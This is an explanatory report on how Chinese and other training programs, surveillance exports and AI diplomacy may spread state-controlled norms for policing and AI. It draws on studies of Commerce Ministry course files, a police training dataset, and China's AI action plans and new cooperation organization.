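# Technical Training Programs and the Spread of State-Controlled AI Norms Across Countries

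## What state-controlled AI norms are and how they could cross borders

Capacity-building is training, advice or equipment meant to improve another state's ability to do something. Governments have long used it for policing, tax collection and public health, and they now use it for artificial intelligence. Ministries and companies invite foreign officials, police officers and engineers to courses on building, using or regulating AI systems. The same sponsors often sell or finance the cameras, data centers and networks those systems run on. China has the largest and best-documented programs, but the United States, the European Union and United Nations agencies also run them.

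The dispute over these programs is about what trainees learn besides technical skills. A police officer who learns to operate a facial recognition system also learns, from instruction or example, when to use it, whose permission to ask and whom to answer to afterwards. Critics of China's programs believe the programs spread policing habits that suit an authoritarian state. Defenders point to crime, poor networks and a shortage of trained staff in the countries that send trainees. Judging between these views first requires knowing what such habits look like in practice.

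### One camera network under two sets of rules

Surveillance AI is software that identifies or tracks people, usually through a camera network. In a city with several thousand street cameras, for example, it could compare the faces of passers-by with a database of photographs and send any match to a police command center.

Police can use the same cameras and software under different rules. Under one set of rules, an officer who wants to find someone might load a photograph and start the search without approval from anyone outside the police. The police keep the footage for as long as they think it useful, and the ministry that runs the cameras investigates residents' complaints. Under another set, the officer must first persuade a judge that the search is necessary, naming the person, the district and the hours. Staff delete footage after a fixed number of days unless a case depends on it.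 A regulator whom the interior minister cannot dismiss may inspect the search logs, fine the police and order them to stop.

State-controlled AI norms are rules and working habits that put AI at the service of state security and public order, with few independent limits on the authorities. The city without the warrant, the deletion limit and the regulator follows these norms. The city with them follows rights-based AI norms, which are rules and working habits that limit state and company use of AI through privacy law, courts and independent oversight. Both definitions include habits because a warrant law protects nobody if the police ignore it. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford similarly contrasts a Chinese "state-driven" model of digital regulation with a European "rights-driven" one, and adds an American "market-driven" model that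 mostly leaves technology companies alone.

Real laws are more complicated than the invented city's. The EU's AI Act comes close to the warrant rule for one use, the live identification of people in public places by police. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans this with three exceptions: searches for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction, prevention of an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and the pursuit of suspects in certain serious crimes. Each member state must pass its own law before its police may use any of these exceptions. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency the police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Under Recital 35 of the Act, that authority's decision binds the police. Two qualified people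 must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the police must notify the national data protection authority. These rules cover only live identification. Searches of recorded footage come under the Act's separate provisions for "high-risk" systems.

China's rules for public cameras, the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), took effect on April 1, 2025. The State Council presented them as a measure to protect personal privacy while safeguarding public security. They ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms, require visible signs, and oblige operators to log who retrieved footage and why. They differ from the European rules in how they treat the state's own access to footage. Article 20 lets state bodies consult footage for law enforcement or emergencies, within the powers and procedures set by other laws and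 only as far as their duties require, but it does not require court approval. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete whatever has served its purpose, so how long they may keep it depends on how that purpose is interpreted. The police supervise the whole system, including their own staff through internal supervision. Members of the public may report police abuses, but a higher-ranking state body decides what to do about them. Article 3 places the management of the system under the leadership of the Communist Party.

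The two texts are only partly comparable, because the Chinese one governs cameras in general and the European one governs a particular kind of software. Comparing them still helps identify a relevant difference. Chinese law restrains hotel owners, camera operators and individual officers, but it gives no body outside the Party and the state hierarchy the power to refuse a police request.

### Three channels and how one deal can combine them

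Norms could reach a recipient state through training, surveillance exports or infrastructure deals. A recipient state is a country whose officials take the training or whose government buys or borrows the technology.

Training includes seminars for regulators, courses for police and workshops for engineers. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Beijing's AI diplomacy from selling infrastructure toward shaping rules and institutions, partly through workshops and seminars for developing countries. Police training has its own framework, the Global Security Initiative of 2022, under which China pledges to train foreign officers. This training builds on at least 205 police and security agreements that China has signed since 2006 (Strauss Center, 2026). A course can teach a norm openly, as in a lecture on why the state should control online speech, or by omission. For example,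 officers who practice face searches for two weeks without hearing about warrants may conclude that they don't need one.

Surveillance exports consist mainly of safe city systems, which vendors also sell as "smart cities". *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) distinguishes these systems from simple camera purchases by their central software platform, which gathers and analyzes criminal records, other government databases, camera feeds, and face and license plate matches, and sends the results to one or more command centers. The buyer therefore gets a way of organizing police work along with the equipment, and it combines databases that a privacy law might keep separate.

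Infrastructure deals cover the underlying fiber-optic cables, mobile networks and data centers. China groups its infrastructure projects and safe city systems under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road Initiative. According to Bradford, these projects tie a buyer to Chinese vendors over time because Chinese equipment works best with later Chinese equipment, Chinese vendors can maintain it, and other suppliers must build to their technical standards. Loans make the initial purchase easier. By Bradford's account, Pakistan borrowed $124.7 million from China's Export-Import Bank, which forgave most of the interest in exchange for a 5G contract for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Pakistan held no competitive bidding.

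A single deal can combine several of these elements. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Manila in November 2018, the Philippine interior department agreed with Huawei and a Chinese construction company to build a system of 12,000 cameras. According to Greitens, the plan included a command center linking the national police, the emergency number, and the fire and prison services, and it aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. A Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion of the project's 20.31 billion pesos. Philippine legislators raised privacy and security objections, and the interior secretary answered that Filipinos would handle all the data. Greitens adds that some safe city contracts also include technical consulting, in which case one contract covers the equipment, the loan and instruction in how to operate the system.

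### Four links between a course and a regime

None of this yet amounts to influence. Anyone who claims that a training program has moved a country toward state-controlled AI has to establish four things:

1. **Teaching.** The program conveys the norm, in its lectures or in its working examples.
2. **Acceptance.** The trainees come to see the norm as right, or at least as normal.
3. **Adoption.** Their state passes rules or installs systems that embody it.
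4. **Use.** The authorities turn those systems to control, for instance by tracking opponents, journalists or protesters.

Each of these steps can happen without the next. A trainee may attend a lecture on state control of data and not be persuaded, or be persuaded but be too junior to change anything. A parliament may block the purchase of a system. If the purchase goes ahead, the system may break down, or work well but be used mainly for ordinary policing, such as catching car thieves. A syllabus is therefore evidence only of teaching, and a sales contract is evidence of adoption but doesn't show whether any course contributed to it.

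Writers on the subject propose different mechanisms for different steps in the spread of norms. Persuasion is the most obvious way that teaching could lead to acceptance. Chinese officials can argue for "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it sees fit. *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (Carrozza, 2025) finds that official writers in Chinese-language texts present the Digital Silk Road as a way to promote this principle as well as a means of connection. A minister who has watched foreign platforms ignore local law may find the argument reasonable without favoring repression.

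Imitation requires less of the trainee. A visiting police chief sees a command center, hears that crime fell after it opened, and wants one. By copying it, the chief can adopt the norm without holding any view about courts or privacy, even if the success story is false. Greitens notes that vendors advertise falls in crime in Kenya and Ecuador, and that rigorous evidence on what these systems do outside China is "thin to nonexistent".

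Professional ties formed in training could work more slowly, by leading officials who already accept a norm to adopt it. A regulator who has to draft a facial recognition rule quickly will ask people he knows, and if he knows them from a course in Beijing, the draft they give him will probably follow Chinese rules. Ties from a course in Brussels would spread European rules in the same way.

Technical dependence spreads norms without requiring anyone to accept them. Once a police force runs its command center on one company's platform, the company's default settings become the force's rules for how long to store footage, who can search it, and which databases to connect it to. Erie and Streinz argue in *The Beijing Effect* that developing countries buy Chinese infrastructure partly to gain "data sovereignty", meaning government control over data flows, but cannot really govern the data without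 controlling the infrastructure. They conclude that this sovereignty is largely an illusion.

A foreign program can also give a government a tool it already wants. A government that has decided to track its opponents needs cameras and people who can operate them, and the program provides both. Bradford describes authoritarian governments that choose Chinese vendors for this purpose. The harm may be grave and the training may be essential to it, but no norm has crossed a border, because the program increased the government's ability without changing its intentions. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because some people have this case in mind while others mean persuasion.

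### Selection and the Polity score

The governments that seek training or technology may be the ones already inclined toward control. Researchers call this problem selection, and it is the main statistical difficulty.

Comparing governments that took a training course with those that did not can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical group of twenty governments shows. Ten are inclined toward state control, and half of those will legalize face searches without a warrant within five years, with or without training. The other ten will never do so. A foreign ministry then offers a police course that has no effect at all. Eight of the control-minded governments sign up, along with two of the others. Five years later, four of the ten governments that took the course have the new law (half of the eight), compared with one of the ten that did not (half of the remaining two). Trained governments have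 adopted the law four times as often as untrained ones, even though the course had no effect.

Comparing similar governments removes the false effect. Half of the control-minded governments adopted the law, both among those that took the course and among those that didn't. None of the other governments adopted it in either case. Selection can also run the other way. A sponsor that spends its training budget on reluctant governments would fill its courses with governments unlikely to adopt the law, which could hide a real effect. Sponsors are selective too. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese systems.

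To compare similar countries, researchers need a measure of what each government was like beforehand, and they often use the Polity score. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Project* places each country on a 21-point scale, from -10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. Coders judge how a country chooses its leaders, what constrains them and how open political competition is. They score democratic and autocratic traits separately, then subtract the autocratic score from the democratic one. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2024) follows the convention of classifying countries from -10 to -6 as autocracies, those from -5 to 5 as "anocracies", which mix autocratic and democratic traits, and those from 6 up as democracies.

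The score records how rulers gain and hold power, so a country with fair elections and a score of +9 may have no data protection authority. Its cut-offs are also sharp, so a one-point difference can change a country's category. The Center for Systemic Peace scored the United States +5 at the end of 2020, which made it an anocracy, one point short of a democracy, and then +8 again for 2021. Since January 2025 it has scored the country 4 for democracy and 4 for autocracy, which gives 0, a judgment that others may dispute. The public dataset stops at 2018 because US government funding ended in 2020, so it describes the countries that bought the earlier safe city systems better than it describes those now sending officials to AI workshops.

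### Three positions

The first view, "digital authoritarianism", is that China exports its model, including its values and governance, along with its technology. Erie and Streinz call this the prevailing explanation, though they reject it. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American democracy foundation, similarly warns that Chinese advances in AI surveillance could help Beijing export authoritarian governance around the world. If this view is right, recipient governments should end up more controlling than similar governments that had no dealings with China.

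Others see demand in recipient countries as the main cause. In their view, mayors and interior ministers need to fight crime with little money, Chinese firms offer them a cheap system with a loan, and these buyers would look for other suppliers if the Chinese firms withdrew. Greitens gives this explanation much weight but does not fully accept it. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) similarly describes Chinese promotion and local politics as influencing each other.

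The remaining view is that local institutions decide the result. Erie and Streinz argue that a country's capacity to resist Chinese influence depends partly on the strength of its own legal and political system. In Malta, citizens objected to facial recognition in a Huawei project, and the project's director promised that the data would stay in the country under a retention policy. If so, the same package could become an ordinary crime-fighting tool in one country and a means of tracking the opposition in another. What trainees heard abroad would matter most where no court, legislature or newspaper could check what they did after returning home.

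## Course files and police training records: what China teaches foreign officials

China started training officials from developing countries in 1981, in an aid program it ran with the United Nations Development Program. In 1998 it began to plan and teach its own courses for other governments' officials. Niva Yau, a researcher on China's foreign relations, traces this history in the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024), drawing on Chinese government papers about foreign aid. According to those papers, China trained 120,000 people from 1981 to 2009, 49,148 from 2010 to 2012 and more than 200,000 from 2013 to 2018. The annual average rose from about 4,000 to about 16,000, and then to more than 33,000. Courses stayed roughly the same size, at 25 to 30 people, so nearly all the growth came from holding more of them.

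Yau argues that the content also changed. The early courses taught basic skills, while lessons on government came from the International Liaison Department, the Communist Party's office for relations with foreign parties. At first the department taught them only to parties that ruled alone or had a similar Leninist structure, such as Vietnam's. From 2008 Chinese diplomats promised "state governance experience exchange" to more and more regions and countries, including Latin America, Kazakhstan and Mongolia, and ordinary ministries joined in. Yau counts at least eleven ministries and Party departments that trained foreign officials in the three years before the study appeared.

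The International, Hong Kong and Macau Training Center, a host institution that specializes in public administration, reports more than 13,000 trainees from 164 countries since 2000, including senior civil servants from Australia and New Zealand and ministerial officials from Cuba and Sudan. CIFAL, another host institution, focuses on information technology and reports more than 2,800 trainees from 135 countries since 2009.

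China is still recruiting foreign officials for training. Chen (2025), in *African, Asian govt officials learn from Shenzhen's economic success*, reported on a two-week Commerce Ministry program for 37 officials and senior party members from ten countries. The Centro de Cooperación Económica Internacional de la Provincia de Fujian offered 25 places in September 2026 on its *Seminario para Cuadros de Partidos Políticos en los Países de América Latina*, for Latin Americans who work on running political parties. China's science ministry wants at least 100 technical courses for 2026, and its call for proposals, the *2026年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南*, puts AI first among five subjects.

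### Invitations and reports

Yau obtained 1,691 files from the Ministry of Commerce, which describe 795 courses from 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had moved teaching online. In those two years the ministry hired 111 institutions to do the teaching, including universities, vocational colleges and trade associations. Chinese embassies typically hear of a course about three months ahead, and the relevant desk at each embassy selects and invites officials. If the Ministry of Public Security has organized the course, for example, its attaché invites local police. An official on good terms with the embassy presumably has a better chance of an invitation, so the selection problem affects individual trainees as well as governments.

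Most courses lasted about two or three weeks. Yau reports that 21,123 people took part, but that number probably counts places rather than people, because organizers wrote the course descriptions before the courses began and the published ones give only planned attendance. The total averages 26.6 per course, close to the 25 places that 68% of the courses offered. Even the planned numbers can conflict. The Guizhou Academy of Sciences' 2022 file for its *Seminar on blockchain and information security technology for developing countries*, which the Atlantic Council released in 2024, lists 20 places in Chinese and 30 in English.

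According to Yau, most organizers also required trainees to submit a report beforehand on the state of the subject in their country, their country's cooperation with others in that field, and ideas for working with China. Yau regards these reports as a steady supply of intelligence, and told RFE/RL's *Is China Exporting Its Political Model To The World?* that they also help Chinese officials decide whether to develop a trainee as a "middleman".

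The published files partly support this. For its 2022 *Seminar on planning capability of safe city for African countries*, the Shenzhen Association for the Promotion of Foreign Economic and Technological Cooperation asked African officials to describe problems in their national networks and what other states and international organizations were doing there. Ningbo Polytechnic, for its 2022 *Seminar on port management for Central and Eastern European countries*, asked only about the trainees' own ports and the basis for cooperation with China. Both organizers said the information would make discussion with Chinese experts easier, and many teachers would ask the same of a class. But if the ministry collects these papers across hundreds of courses, it learns a good deal about its competitors' projects, whatever the reason for any single request.

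### Testing the labels against the files

Yau sorted the 795 courses into six groups and devised the labels. About 25% are "clearly authoritarian", meaning they include explicit lessons on Chinese practices that liberal democracies widely regard as direct infringements of personal freedom, such as administrative control of the media and the population. About 10% are "potentially authoritarian", meaning they teach practices that have sometimes infringed freedom or helped others infringe it, including technologies that could be used for surveillance. Yau judged that 22% could give China access to infrastructure and resources, 5% access to sensitive security systems, and 2% access for information operations. The remaining 35%, labeled "others", include courses on pest control, soybeans and preschool education.

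About 200 of the 795 courses carry the strongest label, and adding the "potentially authoritarian" courses brings the total to about 280. Neither number measures how many courses teach state-controlled AI norms, because many of the governance courses concern matters such as ethnic policy or university management. The scheme also mixes authoritarian labels, which describe what a course teaches, with access labels, which describe what China might gain from it. A safe city course could fit both kinds, and Yau gives no rule for such cases.

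In June 2021, the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences held a week-long *Seminar on national governance for presidential advisers of developing countries*, with 25 places for ministers, advisers to heads of state and their assistants. According to the published file, its purpose was to promote the three volumes of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China* and to extend the international influence of China's system of government. The six lectures included one on Xi's thought and the Chinese political system and another on how the Communist Party builds its organization and capacity to rule. The organizers wrote all this in English as well as Chinese, so the invited officials could see the seminar's purpose and content.

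The Shenzhen Association invited officials from interior ministries, police forces and city planning offices to its safe city course. Two of the 15 lectures were general, on the pandemic and on China's landscape and customs. The others dealt with subjects such as 5G, data centers and emergency communications. A lecture on "intelligent monitoring" explained how to coordinate city departments with the latest equipment to manage public safety, and another covered surveillance networks that link the police, traffic police and fire service. Trainees also made virtual visits to model safe cities in China.

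No lecture title in this list concerns courts, privacy, storage limits or complaints. A police official could therefore finish the three weeks knowing how to plan a camera network but having heard nothing about who should restrain its operators. A course can teach a norm through such an omission. Yau had no lecture texts to check, so this is an inference from titles, and a lecturer might have spent half an hour on access rules under the heading "public safety".

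The same file contains firmer evidence of a commercial motive. The association listed exports of technical products among the course's aims. One of the six lecturers it named was a marketing director at ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and none was a police officer or a lawyer. The city's commerce bureau sponsors the association, whose members include Huawei and ZTE, to help Shenzhen companies expand abroad. However, the cloud computing lecture covered Amazon's system as well as Huawei's, which suggests the course was more than a sales pitch.

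The label given to the blockchain course can depend heavily on which lectures the coder stresses. The Guizhou Academy of Sciences included a lecture on China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, followed by a discussion of how trainees' countries could strengthen network security through legislation. This taught a legal norm very directly. Other lectures covered computer viruses, encryption and the protection of personal data on mobile networks, any of which might appear in a European course. A coder who stresses the law lecture would call the course potentially authoritarian, but "others" would also be a reasonable label if the coder stressed the encryption lecture.

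A training center under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, says it has held 26 seminars since 2015 for about 700 officials, journalists and managers from developing countries. The general lectures in one of its course files begin with Xi's concept of a "community with a shared future".

Yau claims that the courses outside both authoritarian groups also promote China's political system, and the port course is one of the two main examples. Yau cites general lectures on China's successes and the record of one lecturer, the economist Ding Yifan, who said in a 2017 online lecture that "our democracy is the real democracy" and that multiparty politics would break the country apart. Two of the six lectures at Ningbo Polytechnic were general, covering economic reform and control of the pandemic. The college numbered its speakers to match the lectures, so Ding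 probably gave the one on reform. The other four lectures were on logistics and ports, including one on running Chinese ports amid competition with the United States.

What Ding told the port managers is unknown, and a lecturer with strong views on democracy may still give an ordinary talk on growth rates. The college's statement of aims is better evidence. The Chinese version included extending China's influence in the transport and port sectors of developing countries, which became improving "exchanges and cooperation" in the English version. But the college was a contractor writing for the ministry that was paying it, so the statement shows what the college thought the ministry wanted to read, which is related to Beijing's intentions but not identical to them.

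Yau also writes that every course, whatever its subject, has included material on the Party's ideology and organization. The published lecture lists support this claim only weakly. The *Seminar on Building Smart Cities under Belt and Road Initiative* (2021), for instance, had 11 lectures. Four were on China in general, its reforms, the Belt and Road Initiative and traditional festivals. The other seven were technical, and the last of them was "Safe City". Across the smart city, safe city, blockchain and port courses, 11 of 47 lectures were general, and none of the 47 titles mentions the Party. Lecturers may well have credited the Party when they talked about economic reform, but the titles alone can't establish that they did so in every course.

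### China's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to the study the day after its release. In a statement requested by the news agency AFP and carried in VOA's *China promoting authoritarian governance in developing world*, the ministry said China had always respected other peoples' right to choose their own path and social system, and had "never, and will never, impose our own path or system" on them.

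Yau had not accused China of imposing anything. The study describes officials who accept invitations, often because they admire China's growth, and Yau notes that Beijing often tells other countries to adapt policy to their own conditions. The ministry's denial can therefore be true even though the course for presidential advisers had the purpose its organizers wrote down. The two sides disagree about whether to call this teaching an exchange of experience or the export of a system. Yau told RFE/RL that the files show intent and that it may be "too soon to feel the effects yet". The study did not try to measure effectiveness.

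### The police training dataset

Yau's files come only from the Commerce Ministry, but police colleges teach most courses for foreign police. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) lists 863 verified events between 2000 and 2025 at which Chinese police or paramilitary bodies trained foreign security forces. More than 550 of these had not appeared in earlier research. The number of events rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, or about 29% a year. Training collapsed with the pandemic and resumed in 2021 at a lower level.

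The trainees came from 138 countries, but participation was uneven. Twenty-four countries took part only in multinational courses. Western European countries, Australia and New Zealand mostly sent one or two officers to spend a year learning Chinese, while African, Central Asian and Southeast Asian countries sent whole groups.

A typical course for such a group brings ten to thirty trainees to a Chinese police college for several weeks. It begins with lectures on China's national conditions and police system, then turns to the specialist subject. Trainees visit local police stations and often travel to another part of China to see police technology in use, which could lead a police chief to want a command center at home. Trainees regularly receive a copy of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China*. Fewer courses include Xi Jinping Thought or the "Fengqiao experience", a model of neighborhood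 policing and social control from the Mao era.

Greitens and colleagues could confirm 12,024 trainees. Many of their sources gave no attendance, so they applied the average from events with known attendance to the rest and estimated a total of just over 20,000. Those totals work out to an average of about 23 people per event, with headcounts for roughly 520 of the 863 events. The estimate is sound if the events without headcounts were of similar size, but it leaves out unreported events.

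Chinese leaders have announced much larger numbers. In 2017 Xi told INTERPOL, the international police organization, that China would train 20,000 police officers from developing countries within five years, about as many as the dataset implies for the quarter century. In 2022 he offered 2,000 places to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc of Eurasian states. The 2023 concept paper for the Global Security Initiative added 5,000 training opportunities over five years, and in 2024 Xi promised to train 1,000 police officers for Africa. In May 2025 he offered tailored courses to Latin American and Caribbean states without giving a number.

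Either China has missed these targets or much of the training is not publicly visible. Two academics at a Chinese police college wrote that China had trained more than 15,000 officers by February 2017. Greitens and colleagues count 4,118 by that date and estimate about 8,200. In September 2024, the minister of public security said China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the previous year, and Greitens and colleagues could verify about a third of them. They treat their figures as a lower bound.

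### What share of police courses teaches repression

Greitens and colleagues sorted the events by main topic. The shares below are out of all 863 events. The topic counts add up to 843, perhaps because two of them are minimums.

| Main topic | Events | Share of 863 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic capacity building | 246 | 28.5% | 103 |
| Crime and criminal law enforcement | 172 | 19.9% | 77 |
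| Tactics and technical skills | 132 | 15.3% | 77 |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | 8.9% | 47 |
| Security and protection | 65 | 7.5% | 32 |
| Immigration and border enforcement | 57 | 6.6% | 59 |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | 6.1% | 32 |
| International cooperation | 41 | 4.8% | 76 |

Public order and regime security, the category closest to political repression, is one of the smallest. Its courses cover crowd control, riots and "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for suppressing protest and unrest. Some of the instruction is harmless, such as how to keep order after a natural disaster, and the category's largest subgroup trains bodyguards for leaders and international events.

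The generic group is more than four times as large, with 246 courses, and almost nothing is known about what they contained. Chinese colleges gave them titles such as "policework" or "training for middle- and senior-level officers". Courses on regime security make up 6.1% of the total if none of the generic courses included lessons in suppressing protest, and 34.6% if all of them did. If the generic courses had the same mix of topics as the others, the share would be about 9%, but that estimate may be too low because an organizer who wanted to avoid attention would choose a generic title.

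The range widens further if counterterrorism and "security and protection" courses also count as repressive, since the share would then start at 22.6% and could reach 51%. Most of the crime courses, however, deal with drugs, and there is no reason to suspect them of being repressive.

The dataset's categories also obscure some of the worst cases. Chinese paramilitary officers trained Cuba's Black Berets, a special brigade notorious for suppressing dissent, in 2008–2009, 2016 and 2021. The lessons covered riot control and sniper shooting, but the dataset counts them under tactics and technical skills. The training made a force that already repressed opponents more capable, and Cuba's government did not have to adopt a new norm to want it.

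### Surveillance courses and a lesson from Xinjiang

Safe city training falls mostly under "security and protection". Provincial police colleges and local police bureaus have taught foreign officers about surveillance and building safe cities. At most 65 events, or 7.5%, had this as their main topic, but courses under other headings also cover surveillance technology. Border courses teach officers to use facial recognition, and courses on internet crime cover data mining and electronic forensics. A count by main topic leaves out these lessons. It also leaves out training by vendors, because Greitens and colleagues restricted the dataset to official Chinese providers. Companies such as Huawei provide a substantial amount of training as a service to governments that buy their platforms.

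Officials and companies also teach together. At seminars for developing countries in Shenzhen in 2022 and 2023, speakers from ZTE and another state-linked equipment maker, China Information and Communication Technology Group, taught alongside academic lecturers. The courses covered safe cities, urban security and video surveillance. Trainees therefore heard about public safety and the companies' products at the same seminars, possibly from the same speakers.

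The most explicit description of a course in authoritarian policing comes from Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have held Uyghurs and other Muslims in internment camps. In 2024 Xinjiang Police College gave a counterterrorism course to police from Pakistan. Its topics included China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness", counterterrorism laws, intelligence work, grassroots monitoring and the governance of online security. Greitens and colleagues say that only the open reference to Xinjiang is unusual and that the other topics are standard for counterterrorism courses.

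Of the police courses, this one comes closest to openly teaching a state-controlled norm. Trainers presented a campaign of mass preventive policing as a success to officers from Pakistan, which has a serious terrorism problem of its own. The description only lists topics, so it doesn't show whether the trainers discussed detention, cameras or the police databases used in Xinjiang, or what the officers thought of the training.

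### What the organizers keep quiet

Some of the gaps in the record are probably deliberate. Qin Rui, a counterterrorism instructor at Xinjiang Police College, published an article in 2022 on secrecy in foreign police training. Qin warned that some course content and case information was sensitive and that hostile forces in the West might seize on it. Qin added that foreign trainees could be uncomfortable with things that seemed ordinary to their Chinese teachers. Qin proposed assessing trainees for counterintelligence risk and binding them to confidentiality, among other measures.

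Greitens and colleagues infer that there may be official guidance to limit publicity. One instructor's article is weak evidence of national guidance, and the instructor may be recommending secrecy because colleagues are too open. But the inference fits the other evidence, such as the bland course titles and the missing two-thirds of the minister's 2,700 trainees. It also implies that any count of openly repressive courses is probably too low, by an amount outsiders can't estimate.

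### How far the records go

These records are evidence for only the first of the four links between a course and a regime, which is teaching. They prove that the presidential advisers' seminar and the Xinjiang course taught a political lesson, because the organizers announced it. The safe city courses probably taught one too, but the only evidence is what their lecture lists leave out. For most of the generic police courses, the records don't show whether one was taught.

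The training that went furthest beyond the classroom was in Solomon Islands, where a Chinese police advisory group spent 190 days in 2025. The group visited more than 70 communities and 20 schools and ran 57 community policing activities to promote the Fengqiao model. Chinese officers were applying their own methods in another country's villages, which comes close to that country adopting them. But this account comes from Chinese publicity, which doesn't show whether the local police continued the work after the group left.

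The Chinese institutions that run the courses must hold evidence about acceptance, the second link. The University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences planned to give the presidential advisers evaluation forms. The Shenzhen Association set a final test or essay, and the Guizhou Academy of Sciences required trainees to complete a questionnaire to get a certificate. The published files do not include the answers, and trainees who want the certificate or another invitation have reason to answer politely. Yau recommends that recipient governments debrief their officials after they return, when they are at least no longer guests.

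## China's AI workshops and the principles they promote

Most of the Commerce Ministry's course files and the police training records predate China's diplomacy on AI. Since 2024 the Foreign Ministry has run a program on AI, with action plans, workshops and, since July 2026, an international organization. The program has reached far fewer people than the Commerce Ministry's courses, but it bears more directly on norms because its organizers talk about who should make the rules for AI as well as how to use it.

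### From a UN resolution to an organization in Shanghai

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which 143 states co-sponsored. Within two months the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop in Shanghai for nearly 40 countries. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave this account in a speech at the United Nations that September, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), in which he also announced a plan.

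The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, has five goals: infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, public literacy and training, data, and safety. It also lists ten actions for China, including joint laboratories, open-source communities, data in more languages, and policy exchanges on testing, certifying and regulating AI. Only one action came with a number and a date, a plan to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

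Wang also proposed a "Group of Friends", the UN's term for an informal circle of states that support a cause. China and Zambia chair it, and Basu puts its size at eighty countries and UN entities. Fu (2026) reported in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that by May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives. Chinese officials count the September 2024 workshop as the first, so at most two of the three came after Wang's promise of ten. Other ministries may have held the rest, since the promise also covered seminars, but Fu did not say whether China had reached the target.

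In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a broader document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its 13 points include training for developing countries, and its basic principles include "respecting national sovereignty". One point lists smart cities among the uses for AI, and another urges public bodies to be "leaders and pacesetters" in applying it in areas such as health care, education and transportation.

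Both plans contain commitments that a European regulator could accept, such as protecting privacy and removing bias from data. The 2025 plan also recommends regular safety assessments of AI in public services. Neither plan mentions courts, independent regulators, police or facial recognition. This is weaker evidence than the similar gap in the Shenzhen safe city course, which was about cameras and police. A short plan for economic development might leave these topics out for innocent reasons.

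Li also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members and announced that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's newsletter *China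 Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry was still discussing getting the organization running at that point.

WAICO's members have agreed to widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The organization's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to the RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states. None of these functions involves examining how a member government uses AI, but technical standards can still carry norms. For example, a common format for exchanging face data makes it easy to connect two databases whether or not a privacy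 law allows it.

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that China also promised to develop AI application centers with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

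The pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year. The Group of Friends' three workshops averaged about 65 people each, so filling those places would take some 15 such workshops annually. It would take 40 of the Commerce Ministry's usual 25-place courses, a small addition for a ministry that planned about 400 courses a year during the pandemic. China will therefore probably fill most of the places through ordinary courses, and their lecture lists will matter more than the speeches at the diplomats' workshops. China's 2023 offer of security training under the Global Security Initiative, which outsiders have struggled to verify, had the same total and period.

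### A week at Peking University

The fourth workshop took place at Peking University from September 7 to 12, 2026, with representatives from 37 countries. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) mentions discussions, site visits and exchanges but does not name any lectures, lecturers or sites. The workshop's content has to be inferred from the opening speeches and similar events.

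Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin opened the workshop by warning that the world would become less stable if a few countries and companies monopolized AI and the "law of the jungle" prevailed. Liu did not name the United States, but listeners would have known that the warning referred to its companies and export controls. The political message was about relations between states, and Global Times quotes nothing from Liu on what a government may do to its own citizens with AI.

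Engineering was probably the smallest part of the week. Liu said developing countries needed the "underlying capabilities" to develop AI on their own, but six days is too short to teach officials from 37 countries to build models. At most, they could learn what a data center or an open-source model would require.

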